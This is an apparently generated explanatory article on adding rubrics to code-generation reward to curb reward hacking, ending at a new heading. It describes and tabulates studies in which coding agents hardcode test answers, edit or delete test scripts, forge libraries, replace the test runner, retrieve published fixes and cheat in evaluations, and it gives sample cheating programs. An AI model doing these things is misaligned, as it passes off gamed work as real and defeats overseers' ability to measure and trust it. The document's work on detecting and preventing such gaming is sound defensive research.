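# Rubrics as regularisers against metric gaming in code generation

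## Why a metric is not enough, and what a rubric adds

Developers often finish training a code-writing language model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score, or metric, is usually the share of tests passed or the speedup over a baseline. A model can raise either number without doing the task as intended. One remedy is to add a rubric to the reward. A rubric is a list of criteria about how the code is built, each judged separately.

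A small task shows the problem. A function must return the second-largest distinct value in a list, and three tests check it: [3, 1, 2] should give 2, [5, 5, 4] should give 4, and [10, -1, 7, 8] should give 8. This program solves the task:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))[-2]
```

This one returns stored answers:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): 2, (5, 5, 4): 4, (10, -1, 7, 8): 8}
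    return answers[tuple(xs)]
```

Both pass all three tests. Given [9, 6, 2], the first returns 6 and the second stops with an error, but no test contains that list. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues found very similar behaviour in practice. When asked for a rule such as "trains carrying red cars go east", models trained on automatically checked rewards instead listed each train's label, and the lists passed the checker. GPT-5 and Olmo3 did this, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had no such training, did not.

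### How a score becomes training

The model being trained is called the policy because it assigns probabilities to the possible outputs for each task. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the usual reward for a rollout as 1 if the program passes all its unit tests and 0 otherwise. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) use the fraction of tests passed. In both cases, training then changes the model's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more likely.

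GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does this by comparison. The model produces a group of rollouts for the same task, and each rollout *i* gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage raises the probability of that rollout's text and a negative one lowers it. Suppose a group of four contains the real solution, the lookup table and two programs that fail. With the all-or-nothing reward, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training reinforces the solution and the lookup table equally. On a harder task, where only the lookup table passes, its advantage rises to about 1.73. If all four rollouts pass, every advantage is zero, so a model that has settled on lookup tables gets no signal from the metric to stop using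 them.

Dai and colleagues thought incorrect code was unlikely to pass all the tests, since a problem usually comes with several. That is a fair assumption for code that is wrong by accident, but a less safe one when training reinforces whatever passes, especially if the model can read the tests. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a checker that runs only visible tests can reward code that does not implement the intended function.

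### Gaming, bugs and faulty tests

Metric gaming means raising the metric without doing the task behind it. Most papers call it reward hacking, and the formal notion comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They take two reward functions, a proxy and the true one, and write J for the average return a policy earns under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

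J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that a move from π to π′ improves the proxy score and makes the true one worse. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. That proxy is hackable. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is not, because no choice of rooms scores higher on it and is worth less to the owner.

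Safe proxies of this kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies includes all those that act with some randomness, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. Adding tests improves a metric, but by this standard the metric is not safe until it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting the set of possible policies or limiting the optimisation.

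*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces the strict condition with a comparison to a base policy, such as the model before this round of training. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This definition fits many real cases better, but under it a model that looks up answers on a tenth of its tasks has not hacked if it has improved enough on the rest. For code, it is more useful to apply the term "hacking" to single solutions, as with the lookup table.

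Gaming then needs separating from two things that look like it in the scores. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) keeps apart whether the checker accepts a response and whether the response is correct, and the list task supplies an example of each combination:

| Program | Tests passed | Correct? | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorts the distinct values, takes the second from the top | 3 of 3 | yes | solution |
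| Looks up stored answers | 3 of 3 | no | metric gaming |
| Sorts without removing repeats | 2 of 3 | no | honest bug |
| Solves the task, but an added test demands an error message the task never mentions | 3 of 4 | yes | faulty test |

Acceptance and correctness are not always enough to tell two programs apart. If we delete the test with the repeated 5, the program with the honest bug passes all the remaining tests but is still wrong, just like the lookup table. The two programs differ in an implementation property, which is a fact about how the code works rather than the score it gets. Only the buggy program works out its answer from the list.

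Faulty tests are common enough to matter. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports an audit of 27.6% of the tasks in that benchmark, which consists of real repository issues. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject working solutions. OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark could be much lower. In training, though, such a test gives no reward to a correct program it rejects and full reward to one that happens to match the test's quirks.

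### The rubric and its score

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define a rubric as a set of criteria for a given task, each with a weight wₖ and a score sₖ, and give the basic reward as

r = Σ wₖ sₖ.

In the simplest case sₖ is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if not. A judge, usually a language model, makes that decision, although a fixed rule or a run of the code can do it for some criteria. A rubric for the list task might have three:

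- The function computes its result from the input list (weight 0.5).
- It treats repeated values as one (weight 0.3).
- It leaves the caller's list unchanged (weight 0.2).

The real solution meets all three criteria and scores 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0. The lookup table meets only the last and scores 0.2. The program that forgets to remove repeats scores 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7. The rubric therefore ranks the program with the bug above the lookup table, even though it passed only two of the three tests and the lookup table passed all three. These scores depend on the judge. A judge that credits the lookup table with the second criterion, because it returns 4 for [5, 5, 4], would raise its score to 0.5.

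In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) divide the sum by the total weight so that tasks with longer or heavier rubrics remain comparable. They point out that a test-based reward is a rubric with a single criterion ("the output is correct") and a weight of 1. I take this to mean that the formula itself adds little and the gain comes from the content of the extra criteria. To block metric gaming, those criteria have to cover implementation properties that the tests don't check.

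Tests are still necessary when a rubric is used. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) have a judge score code changes from the text alone, and they state that a high score gives no assurance against failures that appear only when the code runs.

### In what sense a rubric is a regulariser

In ordinary machine learning, a regulariser is a term in the training objective that penalises some solutions even though they fit the data well. The textbook example is a weight penalty, which discourages large model parameters. Training minimises the error plus λ times the sum of the squared parameters, where λ sets how much the penalty counts. A model often needs large parameters to match every training example, and the penalty makes such a solution score worse on the training objective.

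The standard regulariser in reinforcement learning for language models is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Dai and colleagues maximise the reward minus β · KL(policy ‖ starting model). The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every output and grows as their probabilities diverge. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for a proxy that correlates with the true reward, subtracting a suitable penalty of this general kind gives a provable lower bound on the improvement in the true reward. They recommend a different distance measure that compares the situations the two policies end up in as well as the actions they take.

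A rubric can enter the objective in the same place. In the simplest form, training maximises metric + λ · rubric score; other forms use a gate, which sets the whole reward to zero when a criterion fails, or subtract a penalty. Take a group of four rollouts that all pass the tests, two of them real solutions and two lookup tables. The metric alone gave this group no advantages at all. With λ = 0.5 the rewards become 1.5, 1.5, 1.1 and 1.1, and GRPO's advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. They would be the same for a much smaller λ, since GRPO divides by the spread. (This cuts both ways: if the only difference within a group is a judge's mistake, GRPO scales the mistake up too.)

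In this sense, it is accurate to call the rubric a regulariser. It discourages some high-scoring solutions, and it is more selective than the drift penalty, which applies to any movement away from the starting model, whether the model learns to solve the list task or to store the answers.

A rubric differs from a penalty on squared parameters in how it is measured. Training software computes the sum of squared parameters exactly, so a model cannot make the sum look small when it is large. A rubric score is a judgement about whether code has a property, and a policy can learn to write code that is judged to have the property when it doesn't. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics and found that the training judge's score kept rising after a stronger judge's score had peaked and started to fall. So the rubric is also a proxy, and its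 score can diverge from what it is meant to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues raise a similar objection to constraints in reinforcement learning generally, which is that they shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints and their weights. I think the shift can still be worth making, because "computes its result from the input list" is much easier to write than a complete test suite. But a rubric has no guarantee like the one for the drift penalty.

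The literature has no settled name for this use of rubrics, and "regulariser" describes it only loosely. Work on code mostly uses the terms validity checks, hack judges and rubric rewards. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses "semi-verifiable rewards" for training on judged criteria. Where the word regulariser does appear, it often refers to something done to the rubric or reward model itself. Yang and colleagues use it for dropping random criteria from the rubric at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) uses the verb for methods that make a learned reward model harder to exploit. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) may come closest to the sense used here. It reports that rubric-based rewards substantially reduce over-optimisation, which it traces to rewards that cannot tell excellent responses from merely great ones. A test suite that gives full marks to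 both list programs has a cruder version of the same fault.

### Grading, selecting and training

People use rubrics on code for three different purposes, and evidence for one does not automatically carry over to another.

The first is grading finished work. Gerek and colleagues score existing patches (proposed changes to a code base) to compare the systems that wrote them. Readers can see from the score which requirements a patch meets, but the scoring does not change the models that wrote the patches.

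A rubric can also be used without training, in best-of-N selection, where the model produces N solutions and a scorer keeps the one it ranks highest. Gerek and colleagues took their method from Raghavendra and colleagues, who used rubrics to pick the best of 16 candidate patches per task. Selection can keep a gamed solution from reaching the user only if the model also produced an honest one. If 90% of a model's passing solutions are gamed, 16 independent passing samples include at least one honest solution about 81% of the time. If 99% are gamed, that falls to about 15%.

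The remaining use is shaping the reward in training. This is the only use that is regularisation in the full sense, because it changes which solutions the model tends to write. Robeyns and Aitchison do a version of this by adding an automatic code-quality score to the test reward. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a trial with language-model judges on 12,000 coding problems that came with unit tests. Training with one rubric score per solution failed to beat training without a rubric on two of four benchmarks. Scoring each solution step by step against the same rubric beat the single score on all four, by 0.18 to 1.47 points. These benchmarks count tests passed, so the results are evidence about whether a rubric helps or harms correctness, but provide little evidence about gaming.

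Rubrics are also hardest to use well in training. Gerek and colleagues check their rubric scores against test results on patches from systems that never trained against those rubrics. A policy in training, by contrast, produces thousands of rollouts scored by the same judge, and every update favours whatever that judge fails to catch.

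## The ways generated code games its metric

A criterion can block a kind of gaming only if its checker can see the evidence. The lookup table for the list task is visible in the source code, but other kinds of gaming leave no trace there. Many of them arise when the model works as a coding agent, running commands and reading and editing files over many turns. An agent's task usually comes from a public code repository. The agent gets a description of a bug and the code from before developers fixed it, and a grader then runs tests that came with the real fix. The agent may be able to find the answer in the repository's history, on the public web, or in test files it can open.

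| Where the evidence lies | Typical gaming | Can a criterion on the finished code see it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | Stored answers; calls to the reference solution | Yes |
| Files changed | Edited tests or grading scripts; altered tools | No, unless the check also covers every changed file, and some changes escape even that |
| Rollout | Searching the history for the fix; copying the published fix | No, because the code can match an honest fix exactly |
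| Behaviour on new inputs | Shortcuts that happen to fit the tests | Only the crude ones |

### Stored answers and borrowed solutions

A program can hard-code the expected outputs, copy them from the test file at run time, or call the reference solution it was supposed to replace. In GPU programming, the "custom" code may just call the standard library. All of this is visible in the source, so a rubric criterion such as "computes its result from the input list" is well suited to catching it.

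*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a report from Alibaba, estimates how often this happens in training. An automated review of a Qwen-Turbo model's rollouts on repository tasks found overfitting to the visible tests in 30.0% of them, more than any other suspect behaviour. Those rollouts passed the grader 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all rollouts. The lower pass rate does not mean that overfitting is harmless, because a model probably overfits mostly on tasks it is failing, where even a useful trick would have a low pass rate.

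### Edited tests and altered tools

An agent can also change the tests instead of fixing the bug. The Qwen team found tampering with tests in 3.7% of rollouts and with the grading scripts in 8.3%. A judge that reads only the solution file cannot detect this, but a program can do so with almost no computation by comparing the test files before and after the rollout.

Deciding which edits count as gaming is harder. Many graders overwrite the test files before the final run, so an edit to one of those files has no effect on the score. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, includes rules for a judge that treat an edit to an overwritten file as a possible sign of intent and an edit to any other test file as far more serious. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) instead counts every edit to the tests as gaming, whatever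 its effect, because the policy given to the agents forbids such edits. Its gaming rates therefore include some runs that ended in a correct answer. The flat ban is easier to use in a reward because a file comparison can enforce it without a judge.

A list of changed files can be incomplete, though. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) revised a widely used benchmark of repository tasks and found that some agents had altered stored copies of software libraries or supplied a forged version of one. Neither change appears in the diff, which records only edits to the repository's own files. They also wrote a test agent that got full marks by replacing the program that runs the tests. It edited no source file, so no criterion on the submitted code could have caught it.

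### Code that fits the tests and little else

Some programs work only on inputs like the tested ones, even though they contain no stored answers and touch no test files. In one task from the same benchmark, the agent had to add a cache, which keeps results for later use. The tests covered only its error handling, so a cache that stored nothing would have passed. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks because the tests were too weak in ways like this.

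Anyone who reads that cache will see that it does nothing. A search algorithm that fails only on rare inputs is much harder to spot, and testing it on inputs the model has not seen is more reliable than reading it. The problem seems to be worse in large programs. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) cites a benchmark called SpecBench, which found that the gap between scores on visible and held-out tests widens as the code gets longer.

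In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes a milder version from his own training runs. The agent guesses which tests the grader will run, writes a few easy ones, and stops as soon as they pass. Fu hesitates to call this reward hacking because the agent doesn't exploit a loophole. A criterion against stored answers or edited tests wouldn't catch this behaviour, but one that names the missing requirement could. Fu doesn't report how often this happens.

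### EvilGenie: three detectors on the same runs

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared ways of detecting gaming on 154 hard programming-contest problems. For each problem, the agent worked for up to ten minutes in a folder with four files: the problem statement, a solution template, the test cases and a script that runs them. It could read, edit and run all four. The researchers had held out a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

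Gabor and colleagues sorted bad behaviour into three classes. In hardcoding, the program stores the answers to some or all of the test cases or reads them from the file that contains them. Modifying the testing procedure means changing the test cases or the test script. A heuristic solution does not solve the problem in general; for example, it may compute the answer for small inputs and return 0 for all large ones. They count the first two classes as reward hacking but call heuristics "misaligned behavior", since a heuristic may be an honest best effort.

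Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning that their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The table shows the results for three commercial agents on the other 145, and its last row covers the ambiguous ones.

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest and right | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
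| Hardcoding | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Test script changed | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Test script deleted | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Hardcoding, on ambiguous problems | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Outright gaming was rare on problems with sound tests and common on problems with faulty tests, where an agent sometimes had no other way to pass. This is another reason to repair faulty tests before writing a rubric. Claude's 20.7% amounts to 30 heuristic solutions, of which 24 also failed the visible tests and only six raised the metric.

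Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to GPT-5.5, in a single open-source agent framework. Gaming showed no clear trend over time across developers, but it fell with newer releases among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that the benchmark is fixed, so gaming may have moved to harder tasks instead of declining.

A gamed solution should pass the visible tests and fail some of the held-out ones. Across the three commercial agents, 14 solutions did so. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics, and four were legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions and three reward hacks on ambiguous problems passed every held-out test, so this check missed them. Claude's hardcoding attempts often covered only a few cases and failed the visible tests, so a filter applied only to passing solutions would miss them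 too.

A language model judge read the problem statement and the final solution file. On the Codex and Claude solutions to the clear problems, GPT-5 had one false alarm and no misses, GPT-4.1 made no errors, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases. On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 had two false alarms and two misses, most of them debatable. In one false alarm, Claude's program computed the right number and used a list of stored outputs only to print it with the exact number of decimals the tests required.

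**File-edit detection** flagged only Gemini, which deleted the test script in several runs and modified it in one. Its solution was correct in all of these runs, so none of the flagged edits inflated its score.

Gabor and colleagues conclude that the judge is highly effective and that held-out tests add little. That is fair for short contest programs, with two reservations. First, people reviewed only the solutions that some detector had flagged, plus a sample of the rest, so gaming that every detector missed would mostly be absent from the figures. Second, the judge's error counts come from Codex and Claude, neither of which edited the test files, and a judge that sees only the solution file could not have detected such edits.

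### Finding the fix instead of writing it

When an agent copies the developers' own fix, the code is correct and can meet every criterion about how it is built. The copying shows up in the rollout, in the commands the agent ran and the pages it opened. A user who wants the patch may not mind, but training then rewards searching over debugging, and searching won't find a fix for a new bug because none has been published.

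The Qwen team found searches through the repository history in 21.1% of its rollouts, even though the team had removed the later commits (saved versions of the code) that would reveal the fix. These rollouts passed slightly less often than average. Only 4.3% of rollouts retrieved solution material, such as the original patch, but those passed 72.3% of the time, about 12 percentage points above average. This shortcut is the greater concern in training because it is rewarded more often.

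Copying can be far more common where nothing blocks it. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports an audit at Cursor, which makes coding tools. An auditing model read 731 rollouts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and judged that Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful ones. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% with the history sealed and the network restricted.

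The drop is smaller than the share of copied fixes would suggest. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points, so a loss of 14 implies that the model could solve most of those tasks without retrieving a fix. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a frontier model that had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. How often a model copies is therefore a poor measure of how much copying inflates its score.

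In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) distinguished attempted shortcuts from successful ones. They removed later commits from the local history and ran three open models on the 300 repository tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual. Three judge models voted on whether each rollout had used the web, the local history, memory of the code from training, or some other source.

| Network | Rollouts with an attempt | Rollouts with a successful attempt |
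| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | 60.7–90.1% | 43.8–79.2% |
| Closed | 58.7–91.0% | 23.9–34.0% |

Closing the network reduced the successes but hardly reduced the attempts. Many of the remaining successes presumably came from memory, which a firewall cannot block. Human reviewers agreed with the judges on 87.8% of the attempts they checked, so the rates are approximate, but the error is too small to explain the pattern.

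Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found the same persistence on 20 tasks chosen to be hard, in a sandbox with no network and no later history. Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway, and some searched the history and then the whole file system. At least one of the eight models tried this on 18 of the 20 tasks. Gui thinks the models learned this in training environments that leaked the answer. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the training. Some of the flagged searches may have been legitimate. Gui concedes that querying installed packages was ordinary engineering in one task about a build failure.

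Gui reports results for Claude Opus 4.8 separately and found no gaming in its runs, which seems to conflict with Jain's 63%. The conditions were very different, since Gui's agents could only read files and propose a plan, and had no web access. Jain also notes that the frequency of attempts depends on the prompt. A developer therefore cannot assume that a rate of gaming measured for one model, in one environment and with one set of instructions, will carry over to a new training run.

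An agent can read a repository's commit history without gaming the metric. Developers look at past commits to learn why code is the way it is, and the rules in *FrogNano* allow agents to do the same but forbid reading the future fix. *FrogNano* identifies confusing the two as the most common source of false alarms. Gui also accepts routine browsing of the full history, even if it turns up later commits, and counts only deliberate searches for the fix as gaming. A judge therefore has to infer the agent's purpose from the rollout.

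### How far gaming can move a result

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. It counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

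| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

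The same choice arises in training, where a reward can count gamed rollouts as failures only if a detector recognises them.

### What to close in the environment

Some kinds of gaming need no detector if the environment makes them impossible. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training coding agents on repository tasks and reports six ways the reward went wrong, with rates measured before the defences were added.

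| Failure | Rate | Defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent reads the git history | 4.6–20.5% | Reduce the history to one commit while the agent works and restore it for grading |
| Agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Firewall that the agent cannot modify |
| Agent edits test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo edits to test files |
| Grader applies the reference fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |
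| Grader needs network access | not measured | Package everything that grading needs with the task |
| Repository build is incomplete | not measured | Report a setup failure instead of a zero reward |

The last three failures corrupt the reward as badly as gaming does, although they are not gaming. If the grader itself applies the reference fix, for example, the reward no longer depends on what the agent did, and a rubric on the agent's code would not correct that.

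Changing the environment is a better way to stop agents from copying fixes from the repository's history or published sources than judging their work. The finished code holds no evidence of copying, and a judge of the rollout would have to tell honest browsing from a search for the answer. Reducing the repository to a single commit leaves no fix in the history, but it also removes older history that the agent could have used honestly. Removing only the later commits avoids this but requires more care. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run whose SWE-Bench Pro score jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, because the task images still contained the fix in their history, and cleaning the images did not end the problem.

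The environment should also handle edited tests and altered tools. Dan and colleagues now apply only the agent's code changes to a clean copy of the task, restore the test files, and run the tests there. A forged library or a replaced test program stays behind in the old copy. This method requires no interpretation by a judge, and it works even for changes that the diff omits.

Changing the environment can't prevent every shortcut. Some tasks need the network, and their rollouts need monitoring, because the Qwen team disabled access wherever a task allowed and still found agents retrieving fixes. Agents can also recall fixes from training, which can't be blocked at all. Ludwig and colleagues reduced recall and the other shortcuts by telling agents to construct their own solutions. Attempted shortcuts on SWE-bench Multilingual fell to between 9.4% and 14.2%. But an instruction is a weaker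 safeguard than removing a file, particularly in training, where agents may still be rewarded for ignoring the instruction.

Withholding all the tests would prevent most lookup tables of stored answers, but agents often need some tests to check their work. A reference solution may also have to stay available because it defines what the new code should compute. A rubric is therefore a natural way to catch stored answers, calls to the reference solution, and other shortcuts crude enough for a reader to recognise. Catching subtler shortcuts requires held-out tests.

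## Writing the criteria and choosing a check for each

To write a rubric against gaming, the writer starts with the purpose of the task. The writer then lists the easiest ways to score points without doing the task, writes a criterion against each, and tests every criterion on solutions already known to be genuine or gamed.

### A rubric for a date parser

Suppose a model must write `parse_date(text)`. The function should accept three formats (2026-03-07, 07/03/2026 with the day first, and 7 March 2026), return a Python date, and raise a `ValueError` for anything else, including dates that do not exist. The metric is the share of these five tests that it passes:

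| Input | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| 2026-03-07 | 7 March 2026 |
| 07/03/2026 | 7 March 2026 |
| 7 March 2026 | 7 March 2026 |
| 29/02/2024 | 29 February 2024 |
| hello | `ValueError` |

The function is for reading dates that users haven't typed yet. This purpose is worth writing down even though it may seem obvious, because criteria that follow the wording of a request can miss what the request is for. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics that human experts wrote to train models on complex instructions. In one example, a user fluently summarises an economics article they are reading in Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. A literal criterion would reward lists of beginner vocabulary. To avoid this, the rubric writers first read several model responses, then restate in their own words what the user wants and why, and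 base the criteria on that restatement.

The cheapest way to pass the five tests is to store the answers. A program could also read them from the test file when it runs, handle some formats and skip the rest, or ignore the calendar and reject any date that looks unusual. Editing the tests would work too, but a grader that restores the test files already prevents it. Skipping a format needs one criterion per format, which brings the rubric to six:

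| Criterion | Counts as | Check | Complete program | Program with a bug | Stored answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works out the year, month and day from the characters of the argument | veto | judge | met | met | **failed** |
| Reads no file in the task folder while it runs | veto | instrumented run | met | met | met |
| Converts any real date written like 2026-03-07 | 3 | run on new dates | met | met | failed |
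| Converts any real date written like 07/03/2026, day first | 3 | run on new dates | met | met | failed |
| Converts any real date written like 7 March 2026, in all twelve months | 3 | run on new dates | met | failed | failed |
| Accepts 29 February in leap years and raises `ValueError` for it in other years | 1 | run on new years | met | met | failed |
| *Visible tests passed* | | | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
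| *Rubric score* | | | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The complete program tries each format in turn:

```python
from datetime import datetime

def parse_date(text):
    for fmt in ("%Y-%m-%d", "%d/%m/%Y", "%d %B %Y"):
        try:
            return datetime.strptime(text, fmt).date()
        except ValueError:
            pass
    raise ValueError(text)
```

The buggy program has `%b` where this one has `%B`. `%b` matches abbreviated month names, so the program accepts "7 Mar 2026" and rejects "7 March 2026". The third program looks up the string in a table of the four valid test dates and raises `ValueError` for everything else.

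A failed veto sets the rubric score to 0. Otherwise the score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by 10. The weights follow *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes rubrics automatically and gives critical criteria a weight of 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. Here, critical criteria are vetoes and have no weight.

The stored-answers program would score 0 even without the veto, since it meets none of the weighted criteria. The veto is needed for programs that mix real parsing with stored answers. For example, a program could parse both numeric formats properly and store one answer, for "7 March 2026". Without the veto, it would earn 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 points and score 0.7, the same as the honest program with the bug. Training would then favour the mixed program, because it passes all five tests and the honest one passes only four.

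### Trying the criteria on known solutions

The criteria in the table are second drafts. Three natural first drafts go wrong on simple programs:

- "Reads no file while it runs" fails the complete program. The first call to `strptime` makes Python load part of its own library from disk, and a recorder of file access picks that up. Limiting the criterion to the task folder fixes this.
- A leap-year check that uses 29/02/2024 and 29/02/2025 passes the stored answers. The first date is one of the visible tests, and the program rejects everything it has not stored. Drawing new years for each run fixes this.
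- "Contains no lookup table" fails an honest program that splits the string by hand and finds the month in a table of twelve names. The criterion has to rule out tables of whole dates and allow tables of months.

The third mistake would go unnoticed if the complete program above were the only honest solution in the trial. The trial set therefore needs honest programs that work in different ways, programs that game the metric crudely, and programs that mix honest work with gaming.

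Criteria that need a judge take more work, because small changes in wording can change the verdict. In Mehta and colleagues' procedure, the writer grades a reference response by hand and checks that the judge's verdict matches. If it doesn't, the writer looks for an ambiguity and rewrites the criterion. The writer then edits the response so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. One criterion prohibited alliteration in a poem, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation. After the writer specified the repetition of initial stressed consonants, the judge's verdicts matched the writer's on both the original and the edited response. For the date parser, the writer would add one stored date to the complete program.

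Mehta and colleagues regard this calibration as a defence against reward hacking, but a single flip tests only one gamed version, and training will produce others.

### What makes a criterion usable as a reward

Mehta and colleagues aim for each criterion to test the smallest meaningful unit, because they found that literally applying the usual advice to test one thing per criterion makes the reward worse. For example, the leap-year criterion could be split into "accepts 29 February in leap years" and "rejects 29 February in other years", but a function that always raises `ValueError` would then earn credit for the second without checking the date. Rubricon's guide for writers also keeps a pair of map coordinates in one criterion, because a longitude is little use without a latitude.

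Criteria can also be too large. If "converts all three formats" were a single criterion, the program with the bug would get no more credit than one that converts nothing.

A criterion should test what the code does. Rubricon has a pruning step in which a model looks for criteria that a response can meet by stating a method without carrying it out. For example, it would replace "provides explicit formulas" with a requirement to compute a particular result. For code, "has a branch for each format" is a weak criterion because a program can contain a branch that never runs. "Validates dates against the calendar" is little better if the judge accepts a comment as proof. "Converts any real date written like 7 March 2026" is stronger because a program can meet it only by doing the conversion.

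The criterion must also accept any correct implementation. Rubricon's instructions include two questions for checking a criterion: could a response meet it and still be wrong, and could a correct response fail it by using another valid approach? "Uses `strptime`" has both problems, since a program can call `strptime` and ignore the result, and a hand-written parser can be correct without it.

Tkachenko and colleagues also tried having a model compare responses with an expert's answer and turn the differences into criteria. They found that the model turned the expert's particular choices into requirements. People who write rubrics for repository tasks are tempted to do the same because they have the developers' own fix, and an agent that writes the rubric inside the repository may see that fix too.

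A rubric that works well for grading students can work badly as a reward in training. In *Rubric Is All You Need*, Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025) had language models grade 230 student programs. They report that question-specific rubrics matched human graders much better than general ones. One of their rubrics gives a mark for each of nine steps in reading a file of cricket players, from creating an empty list to closing the file and returning the list. A teacher may want to see those steps, but as a reward the rubric would penalise a correct program that lets a library call open and close the file. The paper's sample submission scores 8 out of 9 even though it would not compile, because it creates its list in a way that Java does not allow. Pathak and colleagues leave syntax to a compiler and ask the model to judge only the logic, which is sensible for students but would give a policy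 in training nearly full marks for code that cannot run.

Finally, a criterion has to contain whatever the judge needs to check it. Rubricon gives its judge the response and one criterion, but not the task. That judge couldn't check "reads the day and month in the right order" because the criterion doesn't give the right order, but it could check "reads 07/03/2026 as 7 March". Mehta and colleagues likewise put the correct answer in any factual criterion, so the judge can compare the response with it instead of recalling the answer.

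There is some evidence that rubrics written to these rules work as rewards. Mehta and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 900 tasks with 10 to 40 criteria each. The share of criteria the model met on held-out tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, and its scores on two outside benchmarks rose by 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points. However, this was a single training run on instruction following, not code, and they did not vary the rules one at a time. The evidence for each individual rule is therefore mostly examples like the ones above.

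### Should a rubric say what not to do?

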